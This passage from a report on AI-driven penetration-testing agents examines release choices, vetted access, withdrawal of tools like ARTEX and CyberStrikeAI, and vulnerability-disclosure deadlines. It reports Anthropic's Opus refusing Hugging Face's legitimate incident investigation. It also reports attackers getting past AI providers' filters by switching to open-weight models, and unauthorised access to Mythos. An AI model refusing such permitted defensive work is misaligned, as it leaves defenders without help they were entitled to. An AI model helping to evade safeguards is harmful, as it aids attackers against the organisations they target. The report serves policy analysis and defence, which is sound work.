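Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit in the short term, while defenders may catch up later. They stress the difference in cost. In research on attackers who slip new flaws into contributed code, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automatic defences caught only around 62% of attempts. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, also expected attackers to gain first, partly because defenders had hardly begun to use AI to sort and repair flaws.

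The law and the AI companies' own rules add to the difference. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's Opus for help with the investigation. The model refused because of its security safeguards, so the staff switched to an open-weight model. Such safeguards do restrain attackers who rely on commercial models. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task, and the filters stopped 88% of the runs before the agent had used any tools. But an attacker who meets a refusal can switch models as easily as Hugging Face did.

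Garrity disagrees with Happe and colleagues about who is ahead, and argues that giving defenders advanced models currently helps them more than it helps attackers. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of their publication, close to the figures for the two previous years. Mozilla's fixes support Garrity's view and show that the neglect of AI repair that Guo and colleagues described has started to lessen.

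Garrity's figures stop in June, before the autumn attacks, and they count flaws rather than victims. They also show a worrying drop in the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation, from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

Both sides may be right about different defenders. A software maker with a large security team can use agents to remove flaws from its product before attackers find them, as Mozilla has. A school or a small shop can't change the software it buys and may have nobody to install the fixes. For these organisations, the autumn evidence supports Happe and colleagues, since attackers got cheap agents first and most small organisations have never run one.

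### Neglected basics

Many of the people who investigated the autumn attacks take the calmer view that agents mostly exploit old weaknesses that organisations could have avoided. Luo and colleagues' results lend this some support, since the models did well against the 30 flaws in their servers, all of which were public, the oldest since 2015. Greig reports that Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation to the rapid use of dangerous flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days. They suspect that hackers are using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, which shows where the flaw was.

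The view is right about most of today's attacks but is a poor guide to future ones. ExploitGym's agents sometimes gave up on the flaw they were given, then found and used another in the same software, much as the Cairn agents at the East Asian university turned to a zero-day. As more organisations deal with the basics, attackers will have more reason to look for other flaws in this way.

Basic security also takes more work than this view implies, because a small business now has to promptly do chores that it could once put off for years.

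### What tips the balance

Early access helps defenders who are ready to use it. Mozilla got Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting public access, and could switch to it easily because Mozilla had already built its search system around a weaker model. An organisation with no such system would have spent much of its head start building one. The head start may also be short. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 0.59 on attack, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.

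Fixes protect only the people who install them. Firefox normally updates itself, but a clinic's records system may stay unpatched until someone has time to update it. On 8 November VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free health-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks on VulnCheck's decoy servers began within 24 hours, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 in 23 days. The attackers may not have used AI, but an agent would make it easier to attack so soon after flaws are published.

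If agents find flaws faster than clinics can install the fixes, the clinics could be less safe for a while, because attackers can learn from each published fix where to look. For this reason, Mozilla usually keeps its detailed reports private for several months after a fix. The US government now tells its agencies to install the most urgent fixes within three days. A maker whose customers update slowly would probably protect them better by automating its updates than by finding another hundred flaws.

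Money matters too, although testing itself is becoming cheap. AWS's agent could test a small website for a fraction of the price of even a cheap human tester. Happe and colleagues hope agents will eventually bring testing to organisations that could never afford it. But finding the flaws was only part of Mozilla's work, and more than 100 people contributed code to the project.

The ceramics shop has no developers. Its owner could ask the agent to make the repairs, but couldn't tell whether they worked. Taking down the old admin page needs little skill and no AI. For anything harder, the shop should set aside part of its testing budget to pay someone to make the repair and check it.

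## Choosing whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the tool

The ceramics shop can use a testing agent only if the agent's maker has decided to offer it. The maker, which may be a security company, a university group or a single programmer, has roughly five options.

| Option | Who gains | Who is shut out | What the maker can undo | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone, including small organisations and researchers who want to inspect the code | Nobody | Almost nothing, because copies remain | Attackers run the tool on a large scale |
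| Release with parts withheld | Skilled users who can fill the gaps | Users who can't | Nothing already published | Somebody rebuilds or leaks the missing parts |
| Vetted access | Users who pass the check | People who can't prove who they are, or can't do so in time | Any user's access | An attacker passes, or the tool refuses a real defender |
| Internal use only | The maker and its clients | Everyone else | Everything, unless a copy gets out | A thief or an employee takes the tool |
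| Withdrawal | The maker, who stops supplying attackers | Honest users who relied on updates | Nothing already copied | Copies spread without the maker |

The options differ most in whether the maker can reverse them. A maker who starts with internal use can move to vetted access later and publish after that, but can't take back a published tool. This is a good reason to start with a narrow release, even for a maker who expects to publish eventually.

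Happe and colleagues propose withholding a tool if it helps malicious use much more than it helps defence, a test based on the medical rule of doing no harm. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can yet measure either effect well.

Keeping a tool's code secret has drawbacks too. Pasquini and colleagues could find the faults in 12 testing agents because the code was public. The buyer of a closed agent has to trust the seller or pay for an inspection. Closed tools also tend to go to organisations with money and contacts, which already have the best defences.

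A maker might publish the tool but withhold its collection of exploits, the instructions to the model or a specially trained model. This helps only if the missing parts are hard to replace, and some attackers can replace them. The group that Unit 42 followed had added its own attack capabilities to Cairn. Releasing the sensitive part as a compiled program without its source code is weak protection because, as Happe and colleagues point out, language models can now turn such programs back into readable code. Keeping that part on the maker's own server is much safer.

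### SATAN and Metasploit

Security specialists have before now released tools that others considered dangerous. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema gave away SATAN, a scanner that checked the computers on a network for known flaws. They meant it for administrators, but critics objected that anyone could use it to scan a stranger's network, and the US Justice Department made threats over it.

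The disaster critics predicted did not happen. Better scanners such as Nmap and Nessus replaced SATAN, and running one is now routine. SATAN looked only for flaws its developers already knew about, and it reported them without exploiting them. An administrator who ran it and fixed everything it found had little to fear from a stranger who ran it later.

Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore published in 2003, went further by including working exploits, so its users could break into a system as well as examine it. Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and still offers a free version. Testers use Metasploit to prove to doubtful managers that a flaw is real, and criminals use it too. Its overall effect is hard to measure because its exploits often target flaws that attackers would have wanted to use anyway.

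Both tools came into ordinary use, which is the best historical argument for open release. But people had to add each new check or exploit to them, and it became less useful as organisations installed the fix.

### The action against copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program from 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its owner, the security company Fortra, screens customers before selling it to them, but criminals have used older copies, with the licence checks removed, in ransomware attacks. In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an American group that shares threat information among health organisations, began legal and technical action against these copies (Microsoft, *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, 2023).

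Fortra reported that by early 2025 the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% and the partners had seized more than 200 web domains. In July 2024, investigators led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and got 593 of them (86%) taken down.

The 80% fall in visible copies of Cobalt Strike is one of the few measured results for any attempt to restrict an attack tool after criminals have obtained it. However, the figure is Fortra's own and counts only copies that investigators could see. Some criminals may have hidden their copies better or changed tools. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes the fall as one in "malicious use", but attacks did not necessarily fall by the same amount. The crackdown also began 11 years after the tool appeared.

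Sellers have limited control even over the copies held by paying customers. In December 2026, Fortra took its download server offline and revoked every current licence key after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, explains that the new version rejects the old keys, but installations of the previous version will keep working until their licences expire. Fortra believed that the event had not affected its download packages or customer information, but its honest customers still went several days without downloads and had to wait for new keys.

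### An old scaffold with a new model

A published agent can get better without any work by its maker, as Happe and Cito's agent Cochise did when newer models came out. A 2025 copy of a testing agent may be more dangerous today than when its author published it, unlike a 2003 copy of Metasploit, which is now almost harmless.

Happe and colleagues note that researchers who publish attacking agents often defend open release by saying that their prototypes are too weak for real misuse. That may be true on the day of publication, but it is weak evidence that it will still be true a year later.

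They also ask who is to blame when a new model gets past safeguards that worked with the old one. In their example, the agent's maker took proper care and could not have foreseen the new model's abilities. They conclude that the maker helped cause the harm but is hard to blame for it. That excuse is weaker now, because models have since made such jumps in ability and anyone who publishes an agent today should expect a better model within months.

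Cobalt Strike differs from agents in two other ways. It is a licensed product, so Fortra and Microsoft could treat the criminals' copies as illegal. Open-source licences let people copy and share the code, and makers generally can't revoke the licence for people who already have the code. Cobalt Strike also leaves software on the victim's computers that security products can detect. ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server, so the victim's machine has no ARTEX program to find, as The Hacker News points out.

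A reasonable argument for publishing is that one more public scaffold adds little if the model supplies most of the ability, and general coding agents already do well with minimal instructions. A maker can check whether this applies by running the unpublished scaffold and a free coding agent on the same exercises with the same model. If the scores are close, keeping the scaffold private protects almost nobody, but if the scaffold does far better, publishing it would give attackers an advantage that could last through several generations of models. Happe and colleagues want makers to test with at least two models, which would also show how quickly the results improve.

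### CyberStrikeAI's two months with ThreatBook

CyberStrikeAI shows that a developer can do little to withdraw a tool after publishing it. The program connects a language model to more than 100 security tools, according to *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic. Team Cymru judged that the developer was based in China and had some ties to the Chinese government.

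ThreatBook bought the project in late September 2026. By then, attackers were known to have used the program, but the public version stayed online until 26 November, when ThreatBook withdrew it from GitHub and similar code-sharing sites. The company said that it "did not take this decision lightly" and cited the growing use of such tools in attacks around the world.

The program's description promised human oversight and a record of each test, and its front page told users to test only systems that they owned or had permission to test. These safeguards did not stop an attacker, because nothing in the program enforced the warning and the records were as useful to a criminal as to a tester.

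By then the program had more than 1,300 forks, or independent copies, and 7,400 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The Hacker News took these figures from a page archived on 10 October, nearly seven weeks before the withdrawal, so the final number of forks was probably higher. Withdrawing the program on the day of the sale would probably have helped only a little, because the page was archived about two weeks after the sale and most of the 1,300 forks had probably been made before the sale.

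ThreatBook's closed edition changes who can get future versions, but gives the company no control over the forks, some of which were still online after the announcement.

### What withdrawal can still achieve

ARTEX is the best evidence of what happens after a tool is withdrawn. Its author, known as Autumn-27, removed it from GitHub on 8 October. In a statement quoted in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), Autumn-27 said that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and that ARTEX would become closed-source and get no further updates. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day and had more than 6,900 forks by 24 November, several times CyberStrikeAI's total.

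Researchers counted the ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November. Of the 8,427 they found, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the author had removed the original, The Hacker News reports. The number of new pages rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

These figures show that removing the original failed to stop the spread, but not that the withdrawal caused the growth. The attacks led the author to withdraw ARTEX, and news of them also made other people want to try it. Use was probably growing fast already, because if the other summer months were as quiet as August, most of the 831 earlier pages must have appeared after August. Many of the new pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and the count includes a page twice if it moves to a new address.

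The total is also higher than the number of copies running at once. Half of the pages were reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives an earlier count of just over 1,400 by early November.

Withdrawing the tool still keeps the maker's later improvements from attackers and ends free maintenance for existing copies. Those copies may then start to fail as the tools and models they depend on change, although an attacker can use a coding agent to keep one working. Withdrawal also removes the most obvious place to download the program, which may put off a few casual users.

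An early withdrawal would do much more than a late one. Withdrawing ARTEX in August, when few people were installing it, might have kept it rare. But at that stage a maker has little evidence of misuse and many good reasons to leave a useful program online. A maker can act faster by deciding before release what evidence would lead to withdrawal, such as the first confirmed attack by a stranger.

Some of the Cobalt Strike campaign's methods would still work against agents. A hosting company can shut down a server that attacks people whether or not the software on it is legal. But the speed of takedowns would be a problem. After detecting a server, Fortra's campaign takes an average of up to a week to get it taken down in the United States, and up to two weeks worldwide. Many ARTEX pages disappear sooner than that, though some of their owners may have hidden them behind a login.

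ThreatBook could also help defenders recognise the tool, as FireEye did after the theft in 2020. Detection rules that identify one version soon go out of date. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 copies of ARTEX from 11 forks and found that the agents kept changing how they appeared to their targets. Rules based on the agents' behaviour should last longer, because that behaviour stays similar across forks.

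### How vetted access works

Vetted access lets the developer serve defenders without giving everyone a copy of the tool. The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane set out the general idea in his 2022 paper *Structured Access*. A developer keeps a dangerous system on its own machines, and users send it requests through an interface the developer controls. The developer can then record and limit what people do with the system, and cut off anyone who misuses it.

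A programme of this kind has four parts:

- **An entry check:** The developer confirms who the user is and, ideally, why the user needs the system.
- **Levels of access:** Users who prove more about themselves meet fewer refusals.
- **Monitoring:** Software and staff look for signs of misuse in the requests and answers.
- **Removal:** The developer closes the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

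OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in different ways. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks users' identities and has several levels. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded it and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI TAC Program Expands Defender Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026). That month Anthropic gave its Mythos model to organisations it had selected as partners in Project Glasswing, and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Selecting partners leaves out almost everyone else. Identity checks can admit many more people, but the developer knows less about each of them.

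An identity check alone can't establish that a user has permission to test a particular system, and a tester and a thief may send a model the same request. The seller of a complete testing agent can also make customers prove that they control the target, as AWS does. The ceramics shop could pass that check in an afternoon, but it might not count as a "verified enterprise". A maker who wants to help small organisations therefore needs a check that a business with six employees can pass.

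### How vetted access fails

Restricted access can fail by letting in the wrong person. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, cites public reports that three people gained unauthorised access to Mythos. That is far fewer than the thousands who have copied ARTEX. A developer can also close an account once it learns of the problem, though one capable intruder can do a lot of harm before then.

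Monitoring also misses some misuse. Happe and colleagues say that abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show that attackers have got past the companies' filters. The companies can report only the misuse they have found, so nobody outside them knows how much they miss.

Safeguards can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing a real defender. Anthropic's Opus refused to help Hugging Face with an investigation, so Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face is well known and could have passed any reasonable identity check, but the safeguards reacted to what its staff asked for.

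A system with levels of access could prevent some refusals like this, but only if the defender has joined before the emergency. An incident team should therefore get approval in advance, and also install and practise with an open-weight model that it can use if the approved one refuses or goes offline. Running a model on the team's own machines also keeps the evidence in-house.

Open-weight models also limit how well vetted access can hold back attackers. The attackers Unit 42 followed used Chinese models that didn't refuse the work. If the best freely available models are only months behind the restricted ones, vetted access mostly delays attackers. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws, as Mozilla did with Mythos.

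Happe and colleagues favour open-weight models in general, because these models help defenders and can be inspected by outsiders. But they advise the makers of models with offensive abilities to keep the weights private and to check customers thoroughly. The two positions are compatible only if developers can tell which models have such abilities, which is getting harder because hacking skill tends to rise with general ability.

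They also worry about who controls access. OpenRouter is a service that connects users to many developers' models. American companies made more than 52% of the models in use there in May 2026, and Chinese companies more than 35%. These shares leave out people who buy directly from developers, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a hospital in Kenya or a software maker in Portugal may depend on a foreign company, and on that company's government, for permission to test its own systems.

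### What GitHub allows

Makers who publish code must also follow the rules of the site that hosts it. GitHub revised its rules in 2021 after a month of public discussion. According to its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub had been concerned that the old wording could seem hostile to security research. Under the new rules, it explicitly permits dual-use tools and assumes that their publishers mean well.

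As of July 2026, GitHub's rules allow it to restrict dual-use content in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an attack is using the site to deliver harmful code. In most such cases, GitHub makes people log in to see the content. It removes content only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where it can and lets owners appeal. It also says it doesn't use these restrictions to permanently remove a tool and all its copies.

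These rules suit an exploit that infected computers download from GitHub during an attack, but they work poorly for a testing agent, which an attacker downloads once and then runs elsewhere. GitHub can therefore leave copies of ARTEX online without breaking its own policy. Cox (2026) reports in *I'm not going to remove the repository* that several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in November.

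GitHub could widen the rule to cover agents that attackers use heavily, but a ban would probably move the copies to other sites, and honest researchers would lose access to something they need to study. Requiring a login would be milder. Accounts are free, so it would stop few determined attackers, but it would slow casual copying and leave a record that investigators could use.

GitHub recommends that makers include a clear warning about what the code can do and a contact address for complaints, both of which take little effort. CyberStrikeAI's warning didn't stop attackers, but a contact address could at least let people report misuse to the maker early. GitHub is stricter about npm, its library of ready-to-install packages, which it regards as a place for using code rather than studying it.

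### Export controls and intrusion software

Governments have tried to control attack tools by restricting their export. The main agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software", a category meant to cover products such as the spyware that companies sell to repressive governments.

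The wording was so broad that researchers feared they would need an export licence to send details of a flaw to a foreign company, or to take part in a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Happe and colleagues report that researchers, bug-bounty companies and large software makers objected so strongly between 2015 and 2017 that the United States declined to adopt the original version. In 2017 the members narrowed the controls and added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to incidents.

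Happe and colleagues conclude that any export rule for testing agents should exempt research, define the controlled items narrowly and involve security specialists in the drafting. That would avoid the mistakes of 2013 but leave a larger gap, because Wassenaar's controls generally don't apply to software that anyone may freely download and share. A company might therefore need a licence to sell an agent carefully to a few foreign customers, even if a programmer could release the same agent worldwide without one.

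The controls also bind only the countries that adopt them. China isn't a member, and both ThreatBook and CyberStrikeAI's original developer are based there. Export controls can restrict companies in member countries that sell finished attack products to governments, but they would have done little about the tools used in the autumn campaigns.

The European Union's AI Act could also affect a maker's choice. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Happe and colleagues warn that an open-source release might count as putting an agent into service, which could end the exemption and bring the agent under the Act's strict rules if it is high-risk. It is uncertain how regulators will apply this, so a European university should get legal advice before publishing an agent.

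### US limits on model releases in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in who could use the most capable models. In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, according to Happe and colleagues. These companies were meant to be defenders, so the dispute was about how large the vetted group should be.

The government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block users outside the United States from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Particle.news' *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Rapidly Raise Cyber Risk*. The models were still offline on 22 June, when the cyber security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform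 hacking within months.

The order to Anthropic was supposed to keep foreign users out, but it also cut off American defenders, perhaps unintentionally, because the entry check had not recorded customers' countries. A developer that already had this information could have kept some of those defenders connected. Collecting it would have made joining slower and given the developer more personal data to protect.

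A company that builds a testing agent on one restricted model should plan for losing access to that model at short notice. It can make the agent work with a second model from another developer, preferably an open-weight one that no government or supplier can switch off. But this also makes a stolen or leaked copy of the agent more useful to an attacker, which is another reason for the company to keep the agent on its own servers.

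## Reporting the flaws the agent finds

Anyone who runs a testing agent for long will find a flaw in software that other people also use. Telling the software's maker can protect those users, but they are at risk if attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists. The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw after it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes.

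### From a finding to a published fix

Suppose the ceramics shop's agent reports that any customer can read other customers' orders. The owner should take six steps, some of them with the software's maker:

1. **Confirm the flaw.** The owner or a hired developer repeats the agent's steps on a test copy with invented customers, because agents sometimes report flaws that don't exist.
2. **Find out whose flaw it is.** If somebody at the shop chose a wrong setting, the owner can simply correct it. If the fault is in the shopping-cart program, every other shop that uses the program has it too, and its maker has to repair it.
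3. **Notify the maker privately.** Many makers publish a security contact. If nobody replies, a coordinator such as a national cybersecurity agency can try to reach them.
4. **Agree on a date.** The maker estimates how long a fix will take, and both sides settle when the details will become public.
5. **Fix the flaw.** The maker writes, tests and releases an update. Until then, the owner can switch off the page that shows past orders.
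6. **Publish.** The maker announces which versions have the flaw and how to update. The finder can publish the technical details then, or wait until more users have installed the fix.

It can be hard to tell whose flaw it is. The flaw may be in a free component of the shopping-cart program, one that volunteers maintain and thousands of other programs include. Both the volunteers and the cart's maker then need the report. If strangers have already read customers' orders, the owner may also have to tell the data-protection authority, regardless of who caused the flaw.

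The people who receive a report have to check it. The free data-transfer program curl, which is built into phones, cars and many other products, depends on a small group of maintainers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), written by curl's founder, described how seven of them handled security reports. One of them usually replied within an hour. The team then took between a few hours and several days to assess each report, and dismissed most of them. When a flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity and worked out a first fix together.

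### How 90 days became the custom

In 1988 the US government set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, after a worm disrupted thousands of computers on the internet. The centre passed reports of flaws to software makers and kept the details private until a fix was ready. Many researchers came to think that this let makers leave flaws unfixed for months or years, because customers didn't know enough about them to complain.

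Some researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything about a flaw at once without waiting for a fix. Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, became their main outlet. Supporters argued that administrators could protect themselves only against flaws they knew about, and that software makers moved faster under public pressure. In 2001 Microsoft's Scott Culp called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote that year's worms.

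Publication deadlines were the compromise. In 2000 the CERT centre began publishing flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the maker had a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and many others copied it. Project Zero (2019) explained that nobody can know whether an attacker has already found a reported flaw, but that it happens often enough to justify some urgency.

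The rule led to a public dispute within months. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw shortly before Microsoft's fix was due, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a fix.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do now

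In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines, three days apart. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out the new rule for Google's Project Zero, and *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline.

| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
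|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in December 2026 | 90 days | 90 days | None |
| Later deadlines | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | None announced |
| Extra time | Only in rare cases | 14 days if the maker is making progress | Case by case |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without the maker's consent |
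| Full details once a fix exists | On the original deadline | Usually 30 days after the fix, from January 2027 | Usually when the maker agrees |

If a finder reported a serious flaw in March 2027 and the maker released a fix on day 10, Google's Project Zero would publish on day 60, giving users 50 days to update. Anthropic would usually publish full details on day 40, giving them 30 days. If the fix took until day 50, users would have 10 days to update before Project Zero published. Anthropic would normally have gone public on day 30, or on day 44 with an extension, before any fix existed.

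Until November, Project Zero gave users an extra 30 days to install a fix before it published the details of the flaw. Silvanovich says attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so this delay gave "a false sense of secrecy". The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It can no longer negotiate over each one, so it has dropped the grace period and will publish on the deadline without first deciding whether the maker's fix is adequate.

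Google and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues that attackers are at least as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one, so both should have the same deadline. That is a good argument about the chance of discovery, but the harm also depends on what an attacker can do with the flaw. A maker with too few developers should repair the worst flaws first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for them encourages that. But if the maker misses the deadline, Anthropic will also publish the worst flaws soonest.

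Makers who commented on Google's plan to shorten its deadline feared that a sudden change would expose users while makers were still improving their processes. They also warned that developers might prioritize a minor flaw with a deadline over a more serious one without a deadline, and that some makers would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Google therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

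An engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maker's consent, although it may go ahead if the maker can't be reached or doesn't act. This flexibility suits a maker who is working hard on a difficult repair, but a slow maker can't tell when OpenAI will publish anyway. The flexibility therefore brings back some of the problem that led people to set deadlines.

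A deadline also works only if the finder keeps to it. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding reports of serious flaws that were past its own 90-day limit, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those.

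In July 2025, Google's Project Zero also began a trial of publicly naming the maker and product, along with the deadline, within about a week of reporting each flaw (Willis, 2025). Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial. Companies that build on the product get time to prepare, but an attacker with a testing agent also learns which product to target.

### How quickly somebody else finds the same flaw

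Anthropic's main reason for shortening its deadlines is that it believes a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it can no longer expect a flaw to stay private for 90 days.

In a simple model where other people find a flaw at a constant rate *r* per day, the chance that somebody finds it within *t* days is 1 − exp(−*rt*).

| Days since the report | Chance at *r* = 0.01 | Chance at *r* = 0.1 |
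|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 50% |
| 30 | 26% | 95% |
| 60 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 90 | 59% | Over 99% |

At the lower rate, keeping a flaw secret for a week is fairly safe, but keeping it secret for 90 days is not. At the higher rate, even a week of secrecy has only about an even chance of being safe.

Both rates are invented, and nobody has published a current one. Estimates from before AI were much lower. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders found about 5.7% of a collection of zero-days within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15% to 20% for a different set of flaws. In this model, those figures give about a 1% to 5% chance of rediscovery within 90 days, so the old deadline was reasonable for its time. Anthropic reports that rediscovery has become more common but gives no numbers.

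The model makes several assumptions:

- **The rate stays constant.** In reality it could jump when a stronger model comes out.
- **Finders work independently.** Two teams that use the same model may find the same flaws and miss the same ones.
- **Every flaw is equally easy to find.** If half of all flaws had a rate of 0.02 and nobody ever found the other half, the average would still be 0.01, but the chance over 90 days would be 42% instead of 59%.
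- **The clock starts with the report.** Others could have found the flaw before then, or while the finder was still checking it.

The model's discovery rate also includes finders who would report the flaw to the vendor. If one finder in ten is an attacker, a total rate of 0.1 means attackers find the flaw at a rate of 0.01.

Attackers may rediscover the same flaws, which is a reason to fix them sooner, but a shorter disclosure deadline helps only if enough makers can meet it. If attackers find each flaw at a rate of 0.01 per day and makers always finish their fixes on day 60, attackers have a 45% chance of learning of a flaw before it is fixed. Under a 30-day deadline, that chance would fall to 26% for makers who met it but rise to 100% for the rest, because their flaws would become public before they were fixed. About 74% of makers would have to meet the new deadline for the average chance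 to fall below 45%. At a rate of 0.1 per day, only about 5% would have to meet it for the average to improve, because attackers would find nearly every flaw within 60 days anyway.

The case for short deadlines therefore depends mostly on how fast attackers rediscover flaws and how many makers can speed up their fixes. Neither is well known. Until they are, Google's gradual schedule is the safer choice, because Google can see how many makers meet a 60-day deadline before it moves to 30 days.

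### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers, who wrote the fixes, and with companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and could prepare protection in advance.

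Word leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

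The case supports shorter deadlines in two ways. Two teams found the same flaw independently, so an attacker could have found it too. A long effort with many participants also gives the secret more chances to leak. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 39%.

But a strict 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through the two months, and publishing the flaw then could have exposed most of the world's websites with no fix available. Deadlines therefore need exceptions for software like PHP. Google and Anthropic might not have insisted on the deadline, since Google grants rare exceptions and Anthropic agrees separate schedules for software that is hard to update.

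Any deadline also does little about the days after a fix comes out. Each website's owner or hosting company still had to install the PHP update, and few organisations can do so within the 24 hours that the Swiss agency recommends. Protection at a company like Cloudflare helps more, because it can cover many sites at once. But somebody has to tell such companies about the flaw in advance, which again increases the risk of a leak. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan that lets the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). That seems right, because the maintainers know best whose help they need.

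The five days after the release are weak evidence on whether delaying publication of the details helps users. Silvanovich calls instant exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of attackers, and the successful attacks on the decoys fit that model. But no mass exploitation was reported, which suggests that most attackers were slower or that the advance preparations worked.

### curl's flood of reports

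PHP had OpenAI and several security companies to help with two flaws. Most open-source projects get far less help with far more reports.

curl began paying rewards for reports of real flaws in 2019. Language models later made it almost free to write a convincing report of a flaw that didn't exist, and in 2025 fewer than one report in 20 was valid. The project ended its rewards in January 2026, mainly to remove the incentive to send rubbish. curl still offers none.

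Reports then became better and much more numerous. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a change from "mostly slop" to high-quality reports. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but curl's record supports the claim. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), the 14 October release fixed 22 flaws, and the team brought it forward by a few weeks because one was high-severity, only the third such flaw since 2021.

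In September 2025 curl was getting three or four security reports a week. For several days in October 2026 it got about ten a day, roughly 20 times the earlier rate, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). The maintainers had 13 confirmed flaws waiting at the time. A true report takes longer to handle than a false one, because somebody also has to write a fix and an announcement.

In response, the maintainers have asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and only high and critical ones in private, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so few reports to curl now go through coordinated disclosure.

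Public reports let anyone help assess and fix flaws, but attackers can read them before a fix exists. An attacker might combine several minor flaws, or notice that the team has underrated one. curl's choice is still sensible for a project in its position, because a minor flaw is rarely much use to an attacker by itself, and keeping it in a private queue that nobody has time to work through would protect few people.

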